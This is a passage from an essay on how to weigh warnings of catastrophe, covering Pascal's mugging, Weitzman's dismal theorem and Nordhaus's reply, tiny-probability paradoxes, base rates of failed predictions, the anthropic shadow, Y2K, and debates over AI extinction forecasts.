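Taleb and colleagues answer that their principle doesn't stop anyone from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's and may even teach others to be careful. They also set aside everyday natural events, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of them. These replies cover those two cases, but not choices in which both courses carry some risk to everybody, and Taleb and colleagues warn that preventive measures can create new systemic risks. Treating a risk as practically zero because of a long record also means estimating its probability,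 which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

Always choosing the policy with the lowest risk of ruin avoids paralysis but leads to absurd choices. It would mean choosing permanent poverty with a 0.999% chance of extinction over prosperity with a 1% chance of extinction, much as maximizing growth meant choosing a thousandth of a cent over a near-certain $10 million.

A more workable rule sets a limit on the total risk of ruin, then picks the policy with the best average result within that limit. No theorem sets the limit, but the game illustrates what different limits would allow. A player who wants a 99% chance of surviving all 100 rounds can dismiss only one of the 100 warnings. If she accepts a 90% chance, she can dismiss ten, which raises her expected wealth from 19 to 21 times her starting wealth. She can dismiss all 100 only if she accepts a 37% chance of survival.

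She would do far better if she could recognize some of the baseless warnings. Suppose she learns to identify half of all the warnings as baseless, so that the true ones are all among the other 50. If she ignores that half and heeds the rest, she is certain to finish with about 50 times her starting wealth, which is slightly more than the average result of dismissing every warning.

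## The objection that unbounded losses would make every warning compelling

The player in the last game knew that one warning in a hundred was true and how much she would lose if ruined. People who hear that the world may end know neither the odds nor the size of the loss, and critics of the expected-loss rule argue that it gives absurd advice in such cases. The action threshold, C/L, is 1% when the loss is a hundred times the cost of heeding the warning, and one in a million when the loss is a million times the cost. As L grows, the threshold falls toward zero. If L is infinite, every warning with any chance of being true is worth heeding, whatever the precaution costs.

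With an unbounded loss, the rule no longer uses evidence. The criterion from signal detection theory falls to zero along with the threshold, so even the weakest rumor meets it. Heeding every warning then takes as little skill as dismissing every one. This helps defenders of blanket dismissal, who can argue that if the only alternative is to act on every warning, ignoring them all at least uses fewer resources.

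### Pascal's mugging

The best-known version of the problem is *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. He asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal still refuses. He might put the chance of getting 100 livres back at 1 in 1,000, but he thinks getting 20,000 is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger has that much.

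The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values his 10 livres at one happy day, and he considers twice as many happy days twice as good, however many there are. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. This offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the 10 livres, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

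Once Pascal has named a probability, the mugger only has to promise a large enough finite reward. A threat would work as well as a promise, so people who put no limit on the loss L seem forced to give in to whoever describes the worst catastrophe.

Pascal could have kept his wallet by lowering his probability for the magic at least as fast as the promise grew, as he had done with the money. A larger promise would then never have improved the deal. Similarly, nobody can frighten a listener into action by inflating the loss if the listener's p stays below C/L for every L. But honest estimates may not fall that fast, because a being who can create a quadrillion happy days can perhaps create a thousand quadrillion about as easily.

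*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. The advice is sensible, but it seems to protect Pascal only if he overestimates huge offers more than modest ones. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint. He claims no magic and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

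### Warnings that recommend opposite actions

Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the reward for belief would be infinite, so even a small chance of it outweighs anything we would give up on earth. Critics replied that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, or one who rewards only the followers of another religion. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection.

Warnings of catastrophe can conflict. One person warns that advanced AI will kill everyone, and another warns that without it we will fail to stop some other disaster. If both losses are infinite, the expected loss is infinite whether we build the AI or not, so comparing expected losses can't help us choose. Nor could anyone follow a rule to heed every warning.

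If the losses are finite, the comparison works again. Suppose that building the AI brings a loss of L with probability p, that holding back brings the same loss with probability q, and that holding back also costs C. Holding back is better when

(p − q) × L > C

The question is now which disaster is more likely, and evidence can help answer it. But the objection alone doesn't defeat the mugger's argument. Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ times what he takes, so the rival possibilities cancel out only if their probabilities match to within 10⁻¹⁸. If Pascal has the slightest reason to think that paying is more likely to bring a vast reward than an equally vast loss, he should still pay.

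### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman got a similar result from ordinary statistics. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in about two centuries, when warming may have damaged the economy. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then, because an extra unit is worth more to the poor.

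He assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^η, where c is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a common value, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption halves and 10,000 times as much when it falls by 99%. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit rises without limit.

The argument also depends on the probability of such falls. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, and we know how wide the curve is, enormous falls are so improbable that we can ignore them. But we have to estimate the width from limited observations, and the true curve may be wider than we think. When Weitzman averaged over the possible widths, he got a curve that looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of outcomes declines far more slowly as they become more extreme.

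The table multiplies the two ingredients together for three levels of ruin. It uses an η of 2, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a fat tail in which probability falls with the tenth power of the drop. (Drops and standard deviation are on a logarithmic scale.)

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Value × probability, bell curve | Value × probability, fat tail |
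|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0.0045% | 490 million | 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 |
| 0.0000002% | 240 quadrillion | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 23,000 |

*The products show only relative importance within each column.*

Under a bell curve, worse outcomes soon add almost nothing to the expected loss, but under a fat-tailed distribution they eventually add more the worse they are, and the total is infinite. According to the dismal theorem, further observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes it thin enough for the expected loss to be finite.

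Weitzman avoided the conclusion that we should pay an infinite amount by putting a floor under consumption, below which people die, and tying its height to the value that society places on its own survival. The amount we should pay is then finite but extremely sensitive to that value, which nobody knows how to measure to within a factor of ten. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. People should be willing to give up 33% of consumption to avoid the risk if survival is worth 100 times current consumption, which is roughly the usual figure for a single human life. They should give up 83% if it is worth 1,000 times current consumption, and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

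This is a serious problem for cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't make every warning compelling, and Weitzman didn't think it did. He listed other possible disasters, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems", and compared two of them with climate change. Astronomers know a good deal about the orbits of asteroids and how often they have hit the Earth. Weitzman's very crude estimate gave a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming within about two centuries, which made a climate cataclysm some 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid strike. He was also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, which Taleb wants severely restricted. Weitzman argued that natural selection has already tried countless mutations and wild plants have survived the competition. Both comparisons rely on evidence about the particular danger, which a rule of heeding every warning would ignore.

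### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modeling of climate change, answered that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In the draft of his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), he first disputes the utility assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, we should pay even if the probability of a strike is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor does the same, so on this point they disagree mainly about how much the choice of floor matters.

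Nordhaus also argues that the tail has to be very fat for the expected value of an extra unit of consumption to be infinite. In his simplified version, k measures how quickly the probability of a fall in consumption shrinks as the fall gets larger, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value is finite as long as η is less than k + 1.

To estimate k, he looked at economic output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Disasters were surprisingly common, and output fell by more than half over a decade in about 1.1% of cases. But k was between 3.7 and 4.5 for most definitions of a disaster, and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lowest of these figures, the theorem would need an η of about 3.4, well above the usual 2.

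The data are useful for predicting the next civil war but less useful for predicting the end of civilization, because each country collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid. The tail also seems to get fatter among the worst cases, though the most extreme ones all come from Liberia.

Nordhaus's better argument is that even an infinite expected loss may not affect which policy we should choose. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, they would add the same loss to every policy, and we could ignore them when choosing. A large possible loss is therefore a reason to act only if some precaution would reduce it.

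In the published version of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. In the same issue of the journal, Weitzman (2011) maintained in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that improbable disasters were almost bound to influence the analysis. Both can be right, because a 1% chance of catastrophe may dominate a calculation in which a chance of 10 to the power of minus one million should count for nothing.

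### What it costs to refuse the mugger

Philosophers have looked for a general principle that would let Pascal keep his wallet, and every candidate has an unwelcome consequence.

Someone asked to pay to prevent an unlikely catastrophe could accept that he should. This follows from fanaticism, the view that a large enough stake outweighs any probability, however small. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 because he thought the alternatives were worse. One of his arguments is that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. But if we accept fanaticism, anyone who describes a large enough stake can direct our lives, and our only defense is to give the claim a small enough probability.

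Limiting utility, so that no outcome counts as more than a fixed amount of good or harm, also blocks the mugger's argument. If the worst possible loss counts as a million times as bad as taking a precaution, the action threshold cannot fall below one in a million. But very large losses then count almost equally. Suppose the death of 10 billion people counts as 90% of the maximum loss. A person who applies this limit would rather accept an 89% chance that a trillion people die than the certainty that 10 billion do, even though the expected number of deaths is 89 times as high. This seems callous if the lives are equally real.

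The remaining proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton suggested in 2019 a cutoff of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion. Condorcet and Borel had earlier suggested cutoffs of around 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The highest cutoff is 20 billion times the lowest, and choosing between them seems to be a matter of taste. Pascal put the probability that the mugger would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so Monton's cutoff would let him keep his wallet, but he would still have to give it to a mugger who seemed ten times as trustworthy.

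A cutoff also gives different answers depending on how one divides a risk. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, a person would ignore a daily 1 in 10 million chance of death. Over 80 years that adds up to a risk of about 1 in 340, which the same person would take seriously if it came all at once. Weitzman also objects to cutoffs, arguing that a small and imprecise probability shouldn't be set to zero just because that makes the analysis easier.

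Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more selective reason for ignoring such numbers. When Pascal says "one in 10 quadrillion", he has no model in which one mugger in every 10 quadrillion tells the truth. He can imagine a few stories in which this mugger is honest and many more in which he isn't, and he uses the number to express that vague uncertainty. A calculated chance of an asteroid strike may be just as small but is much better supported. This distinction helps in judging warnings because it depends on where a probability comes from, not only on its size.

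Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem arises even without multiplying probabilities by values. Suppose a woman is certain to live one more happy day. She may exchange this for a 99% chance of 10 days, then exchange that for a 98.01% chance of 100 days, and so on. Each exchange multiplies her chance by 0.99 and the number of days by ten. Every exchange looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them she has given up a certain day for a chance of about 1 in 540 million of living for 10²⁰⁰⁰ days.

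She has three options:

- She can make all the exchanges and approve of the result. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it amounts to fanaticism.
- She can stop somewhere along the way. She must then say that at this point no prize, however much larger, could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Limiting utility and ignoring tiny probabilities both lead to it.
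- She can say that every exchange is an improvement but that the last gamble is no better than the certain day. Her preferences then go round in a circle, and someone could charge her a fee for each trip.

Most people will probably choose timidity and feel uneasy about where they stopped. But a person who stops at one chance in a quadrillion, or even one in a million, has no excuse for ignoring a chance of one in a hundred. The paradox is therefore no reason to dismiss ordinary warnings, although it does show that expected loss is not a sufficient guide when probabilities are tiny and losses are enormous.

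### When precautions threaten catastrophe too

Sunstein's charge that a strong precautionary rule is paralyzing doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A government that banned anything that might cause a catastrophe would have to ban nuclear power, because a reactor might melt down. But if the country burned more coal instead, it would add to the risk of catastrophic warming, so the same rule would forbid the ban. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others, as when supporters of a ban think about meltdowns but not about the coastal flooding that warming could cause.

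Weitzman saw the same difficulty in his own result. He admitted that he didn't know whether taking it too literally would "freeze all progress", or how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power, deliberate interference with the climate and storing carbon in the ocean floor.

If the possible losses are infinite, the government cannot use expected loss to choose between courses of action, because a 5% chance and a 0.001% chance of an infinite loss are equally bad in expectation. If the losses are finite, it can compare the two risks and choose the smaller. The argument does not support dismissing all warnings either, since carrying on as before may also end in catastrophe.

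Even if precautions were perfectly safe, taking all of them could be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if averting each one on its own would be worth the cost. Judging each warning separately ignores how much of the budget has already gone to other precautions.

Suppose a country faces five equally serious threats. Averting any one of them costs 20% of the country's original income, and people would give up as much as 25% to avert that one alone. Each precaution is worth its cost when considered separately, but paying for all five would take the country's entire income.

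The best number is smaller than the budget allows, because each cut in income hurts more than the last. Suppose the harm from lower income is 100 × (1/c − 1), where c is the share of income left. (This corresponds to an η of 2.) Giving up 25% of income then does 33 units of harm, so that must be the expected harm from each threat.

| Threats averted | Income left | Harm from lower income | Expected harm from remaining threats | Total harm |
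|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 167 | 167 |
| 1 | 80% | 25 | 133 | **158** |
| 2 | 60% | 67 | 100 | 167 |
| 3 | 40% | 150 | 67 | 217 |
| 4 | 20% | 400 | 33 | 433 |
| 5 | 0% | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited |

The country should avert one threat and live with the other four. The first precaution prevents 33 units of harm and does 25. The second would prevent another 33 but do 42, because paying for the first has left the country poorer. If each precaution had cost 2% of income, the country could have afforded all five.

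Real threats differ in size and in the cost of averting them, so the choice is harder. Martin and Pindyck considered seven, including a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, the best set to avert depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are. C in the action threshold should therefore be the cost of a precaution given everything else the society is paying for. A government that heeds expensive warnings in the order they arrive may run out of money before it reaches the important ones.

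### Whether real warnings are Pascalian

Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise. Hubinger gave human extinction from AI more than one chance in ten within a decade, which is more than 200 trillion times Monton's cutoff. Acting on a probability that high can be justified without an enormous L.

The United Nations' climate panel calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is 5% or less. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, fall in that range. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century. He leans toward 1%, but admits that the numbers are "basically made-up".

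The probabilities become tiny again when one person asks what a single contribution will achieve. Suppose a $1 billion program would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. A $100 donation would then lower it by about one in a trillion. One taxpayer's share of a flood barrier also lowers the risk of flooding by a tiny amount, and nobody thinks this makes flood barriers a form of Pascal's mugging. For a government, the relevant figure is how much the whole program lowers the risk.

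It is harder to say what justifies the 1%. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this question in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which examines the value of preventing extinction. If humanity faces high risks in every century, surviving one danger only protects it until the next, so the gain is modest. The gain becomes astronomical if we are living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is probably false.

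In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replied that a high-stakes case can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. Suppose there is a 99% chance that preventing extinction is worth 1 unit and a 1% chance that it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To show that the stakes are low, a skeptic has to show that the high-stakes case has a negligible probability, unless some equally likely case would cancel it out.

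Thorstad replied in December 2025 that Chappell had given a "nontrivial" probability to a very strong claim without arguing for it. He argued that anyone can invent a high-stakes possibility, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give this "time of carols" a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because so many of them contradict one another.

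The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the versions that produce the largest values, existential risk is now 10% to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. If each claim has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.8%. If each has a 1% chance, the probability is one in 100 million. Thorstad argues that each unsupported guess reduces the enormous expected value of preventing extinction, and that relying on many such guesses may leave none. He doesn't think this always defeats the case for prevention.

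Chappell responded that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who consider the hypothesis absurd. He argued that reasonable people start from different probabilities, and that neither side can treat its own as the default and expect the other to do all the arguing. He also considered a time of perils far more credible than a time of carols. One reason to agree is that people generally want to survive and will try to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone would work to bring about a time of carols.

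Chappell is right about the logic, but Thorstad is also right that we can't get the probability from the logic alone. Neither 1% nor 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is a modest default, so anyone who relies on either figure needs reasons for it. If people assigned 1% to anything they couldn't rule out, they could assign it to a thousand incompatible stories at once, and the total would exceed 100%. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ expresses more confidence than almost any evidence could justify.

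A reader commenting on Chappell's essay first objected that anyone who expects a very long future must give near-zero probabilities to extinction in later centuries, which looks just as overconfident as rejecting the time of perils. The reader then withdrew the objection, because the expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk in the Nth century is 1 in N. That risk is 2% in the 50th century and 1% in the 100th, and neither seems extreme. But the first 100 million centuries, roughly the age of the universe so far, contribute only about 19 centuries to the expected total. For the future to have astronomical expected value within any period we can sensibly discuss, the risk must fall faster or the population must grow enormously, and both claims need support.

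Much of this dispute is about the size of the loss, L, but a warning that everyone may die within a decade can justify large precautions without an astronomical L. Under Mueller and Stewart's formula, the lives of Americans now alive are enough to justify them at a risk far below 1%. The calculation still needs a probability, and Thorstad's demand applies to that too. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor the far lower figure that Mueller's argument requires is reasonable just because someone has stated it.

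## What a record of failed predictions can show

Someone who distrusts the available probability estimates can instead count how many past warnings came true. Mueller's list of failed forecasts can be used this way, since civilization has outlasted every forecast on it. If the next warning is like those, it is probably false too. How confident one can be depends on the number of past cases and on whether they resemble the next one.

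### The rule of three

Medical researchers face the same question when nobody in a drug trial has a certain side effect. The drug may never cause it, or may cause it too rarely for it to appear in the trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, gives the standard answer, known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

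The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events in n cases. If each case has probability p of producing the event, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. At a true rate of 3/n, the chance is about e⁻³, or 5%, and at higher rates it is lower.

After 100 failed warnings, the bound is 3%, which is below the action threshold only for people whose loss ratio is under about 33. At a loss ratio of 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%. Without other evidence, it would take about 30,000 failed warnings to bring the bound below that, or nearly 600 years at one a week.

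| Loss ratio (L/C) | Action threshold | Failures needed, using the 95% bound | Failures needed, using Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 8 |
| 100 | 1% | 300 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 998 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 9,998 |

The last column is there because the bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate is probably a good deal lower. To work out an expected loss, someone unsure of p should use its average over all the rates that seem possible. One such average comes from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century. It gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without an event, or about 1% after 100 such cases.

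Laplace's rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any cases came in, which hardly anyone believes about the end of the world. Another common way of expressing ignorance gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and it produces an estimate of 0.5% from the same 100 failures. Someone with a loss ratio of 150, and so a threshold of 0.67%, should heed the next warning on Laplace's estimate but dismiss it on the lower one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting decisions, and they prefer to start from whatever one already knows.

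A person who already expects nearly all predictions of catastrophe to fail may learn very little from a record of failures. Suppose she thinks that 1 in 1,000 such predictions is true, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen 1,000 cases. Another 100 failures would lower her estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

The opposite mistake is to use the bound as an estimate, which can overstate the risk. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A trial of 300 people with no cases gives a bound of 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. Similarly, 100 failed prophecies don't rule out a success rate of 3%, but they give no reason to believe the rate is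 that high.

How much the base rate should count against a particular warning also depends on the evidence for that warning. A hundred failed predictions are a good reason to ignore a warning that comes with no evidence, but a much weaker reason to ignore one that comes with some.

The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and have the same probability of coming true. But several of the people on Mueller's list were warning about another world war, so their failed predictions should count as one case. Counting years instead of predictions avoids this problem. The 81 years since 1945 have passed without a nuclear war, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the annual probability. At that rate, the chance of getting through another 81 years would be about one in twenty. The long peace therefore rules out Morgenthau's certainty but is compatible with a risk that few people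 would call negligible.

The guide to reviewing trials recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to a record of failed predictions. People who compile lists of false warnings have usually not searched thoroughly for true ones, and a warning without a date cannot yet be counted as false.

### Choosing the cases to count

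A reference class is the set of past cases with which one groups a new case. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complained about a careless way of choosing one. People kept telling him that there was once a panic about coffee, that coffee turned out to be safe, and that AI would therefore be safe. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He wrote that one might as well argue that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

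Alexander looked for a better argument and suggested that the example may be meant to remind listeners of other needless panics, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. But they could equally well remember tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which killed or poisoned many people because hardly anyone worried soon enough. To use the first list as a guide, one would have to show that needless panic is more common than complacency. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

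People who warn of catastrophe also argue from failed predictions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This example shows only that a confident dismissal has been wrong at least once.

How far an example should move us depends on how the speaker found it. A panic picked at random from all past panics would be slight evidence about the rest. A panic that somebody went looking for shows that at least one was baseless, which everybody knew already. (Coffee isn't even a good example. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared coffee houses as places to plot revolutions, and that people did plot revolutions in them.)

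Few serious skeptics rely on a single example, so criticizing that approach does not answer them. Mueller, for instance, offers a long series of failures and an explanation for them. But a longer list has the same defect as a single example if it is chosen in the same way.

The list also mixes two kinds of claim. Nobody has ever correctly predicted human extinction, so warnings of extinction have a success rate of zero. Warnings of mass death have done better, and Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as disasters that fulfilled them. Warnings about overpopulation, a common example of failed predictions, were about mass death rather than extinction, so they belong to the class that includes some successes.

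Mueller counts the British prime minister's warning about the next war as a failure because the war did not wipe out European civilization. But the war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people. Anyone who had dismissed the warning as exaggerated would have been unprepared for that war. Whether the warning was false depends on how closely a disaster has to match its description.

Warnings of smaller dangers have an even better record. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies over health dangers between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had collected them without knowing how most would turn out. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so dismissing all of them would have been wrong 58% of the time.

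Scares about food additives or coffee are weak evidence about the end of the world. Restricting the class to warnings more like the new one makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer cases. If six closely matching warnings had all failed, the upper bound on the chance that such a warning is correct would be 39%, which rules out few of the views people hold.

### Looking for failed predictions about AI

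The closest comparison for a warning about AI would be an earlier warning about AI. Critics often say that AI safety advocates have raised false alarms, because new models keep coming out without causing a catastrophe. Around the end of 2024, one advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and none of the replies contained one.

Some replies came fairly close to identifying a failed prediction. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had proposed in 2023 that models trained with at least 10²³ calculations belonged in a category that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above that threshold, and those models caused no such harm. But the proposal was for regulation, and someone can want to regulate a danger without predicting that it will occur. According to another reply, the protest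 group StopAI had once claimed that every model above this threshold risked causing extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The advocate could not verify this but did not find it surprising.

The advocate admitted the search's obvious limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already sympathetic, and no search of this kind can prove that something doesn't exist. The standard for a failed prediction was also demanding, because a vague warning can't be shown to be false. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false until 2043.

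If the search was roughly right, it removes one reason for dismissing warnings about AI but gives no reason to believe them, because a class with no failures and no successes has a sample size of zero. The advocate did offer a future test, conceding that it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not emerged within ten years at most.

The advocate also checked whether earlier technologies had caused fears of extinction. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s worried about overhead electric wires, which had killed several people. The advocate found no sign that anybody expected either technology to end the human race. Some people did think that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed that it was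 safe.

Panics about technology are common, while experts rarely warn that their own technology may kill everyone. This difference is a fair reply to someone who compares fears about AI with fears about trains, but it is a weaker reply to Mueller, whose best examples are warnings about war from respected scholars.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

No living person could find a past human extinction in the record, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes survivors underestimate the risk of extinction. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

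Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, of which 100 suffer a large asteroid strike. The strike kills everyone on 90 of these, so people remain on 910 planets, only 10 of which have a crater. Astronomers who estimated the chance of a strike from the craters on these 910 planets would get about 1.1%, when it was really 10%. The deadlier the strikes, the larger the underestimate, and if every strike killed everyone, no astronomer would find a crater.

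In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the argument, denying that the missing histories bias our estimates in the way that survivorship bias would. The planets can illustrate why. An astronomer who finds no crater knows that there was no strike and that she is alive. The probability of both facts is 90% if strikes have a 10% chance and 99% if they have a 1% chance. An immortal astronomer, who would have survived any strike, would get the same two figures for finding no crater. The empty record therefore supports the lower rate equally well for both astronomers.

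The shadow returns if the astronomer takes her own existence for granted and considers only planets that still have people. Among those, the chance of finding no crater is 98.9% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one, so finding none is almost no evidence for the lower rate. The dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, and it seems reasonable that they may. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

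Whoever is right about the anthropic shadow, it matters only for events that would have killed nearly everyone able to report them. A nuclear war in the 1980s would almost certainly have left survivors, as would the famines that some people predicted for the 1970s, so the anthropic shadow can't explain why those predictions failed.

### Warnings that people heeded

People sometimes call a warning false because nothing happened after they acted on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and might misread 2000, which could cause failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. The United States and Russia worked together to prevent a fault in either country's early-warning system from leading to a nuclear launch. January 1, 2000 passed quietly, and people began using "Y2K" to mean a panic about nothing.

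The quiet New Year was very weak evidence against the warning. Suppose there was a 50% chance of serious failures without repairs, and the repairs cut that chance by 95%. A quiet New Year then had a probability of 97.5%, compared with 100% if the danger was imaginary. It was therefore only about 1.03 times as likely if the skeptics were right as if the warning was right. If nobody had repaired anything, it would have been twice as likely.

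This doesn't prove that the Y2K repairs were necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most of the money was wasted or misdirected, since countries and small businesses that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. That comparison is much better evidence than the quiet New Year, because those that did little serve as a control group. The control is rough, since countries that started late could use software that others had already fixed, and many of them depended less on computers.

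The warning seems to have been right about the fault but to have exaggerated its consequences. A list that sorts warnings only into true and false can't record this. If everyone had dismissed such warnings, nobody would have made repairs, and even the outcomes in countries that did little don't show what would have happened then.

### Warnings repeated as the danger approaches

Alexander described a patient who wants to take an experimental drug on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast in December 2024. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg, and later 500 mg, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

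Three of the doctor's four warnings were false, so a patient who judged them by their accuracy would have ignored the fourth. Alexander concludes that if something will happen at an unknown time, a warning that it may happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction.

In a simple model, a clean record can be a reason for more concern about the next step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, and that otherwise it becomes lethal at one of ten dose steps, each equally likely.

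| Steps survived | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next step kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 91% | 9.1% |

With each safe step, the patient rightly becomes more confident that the drug is harmless. But the next step also becomes more dangerous, because if there is a lethal dose, fewer doses remain that could be it. The rule of three cannot produce this result because it assumes that every case carries the same risk.

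The model's result depends on the assumption that a lethal dose, if there is one, must lie within ten steps. If it could lie anywhere up to a million steps, surviving nine would barely change the estimated risk. Doctors have good reason to expect danger to rise with the dose, since most drugs are poisonous in large enough amounts. Anyone applying the argument to AI has to show that more capable models are like larger doses, which the skeptics dispute. A preacher who predicts the end of the world every January could also claim that he will be wrong every time but the last, even if he had no reason to think the end was getting closer.

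The doctor's confidence matters too, as Morgenthau's did. Suppose she gave a 10% chance of death before each of the first three doses. If her estimates were right, the patient had a 73% chance of surviving all three, so the patient's survival doesn't count against her. If she had said 90% each time, the chance of survival would have been one in a thousand, and the patient could reasonably have consulted another doctor.

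### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

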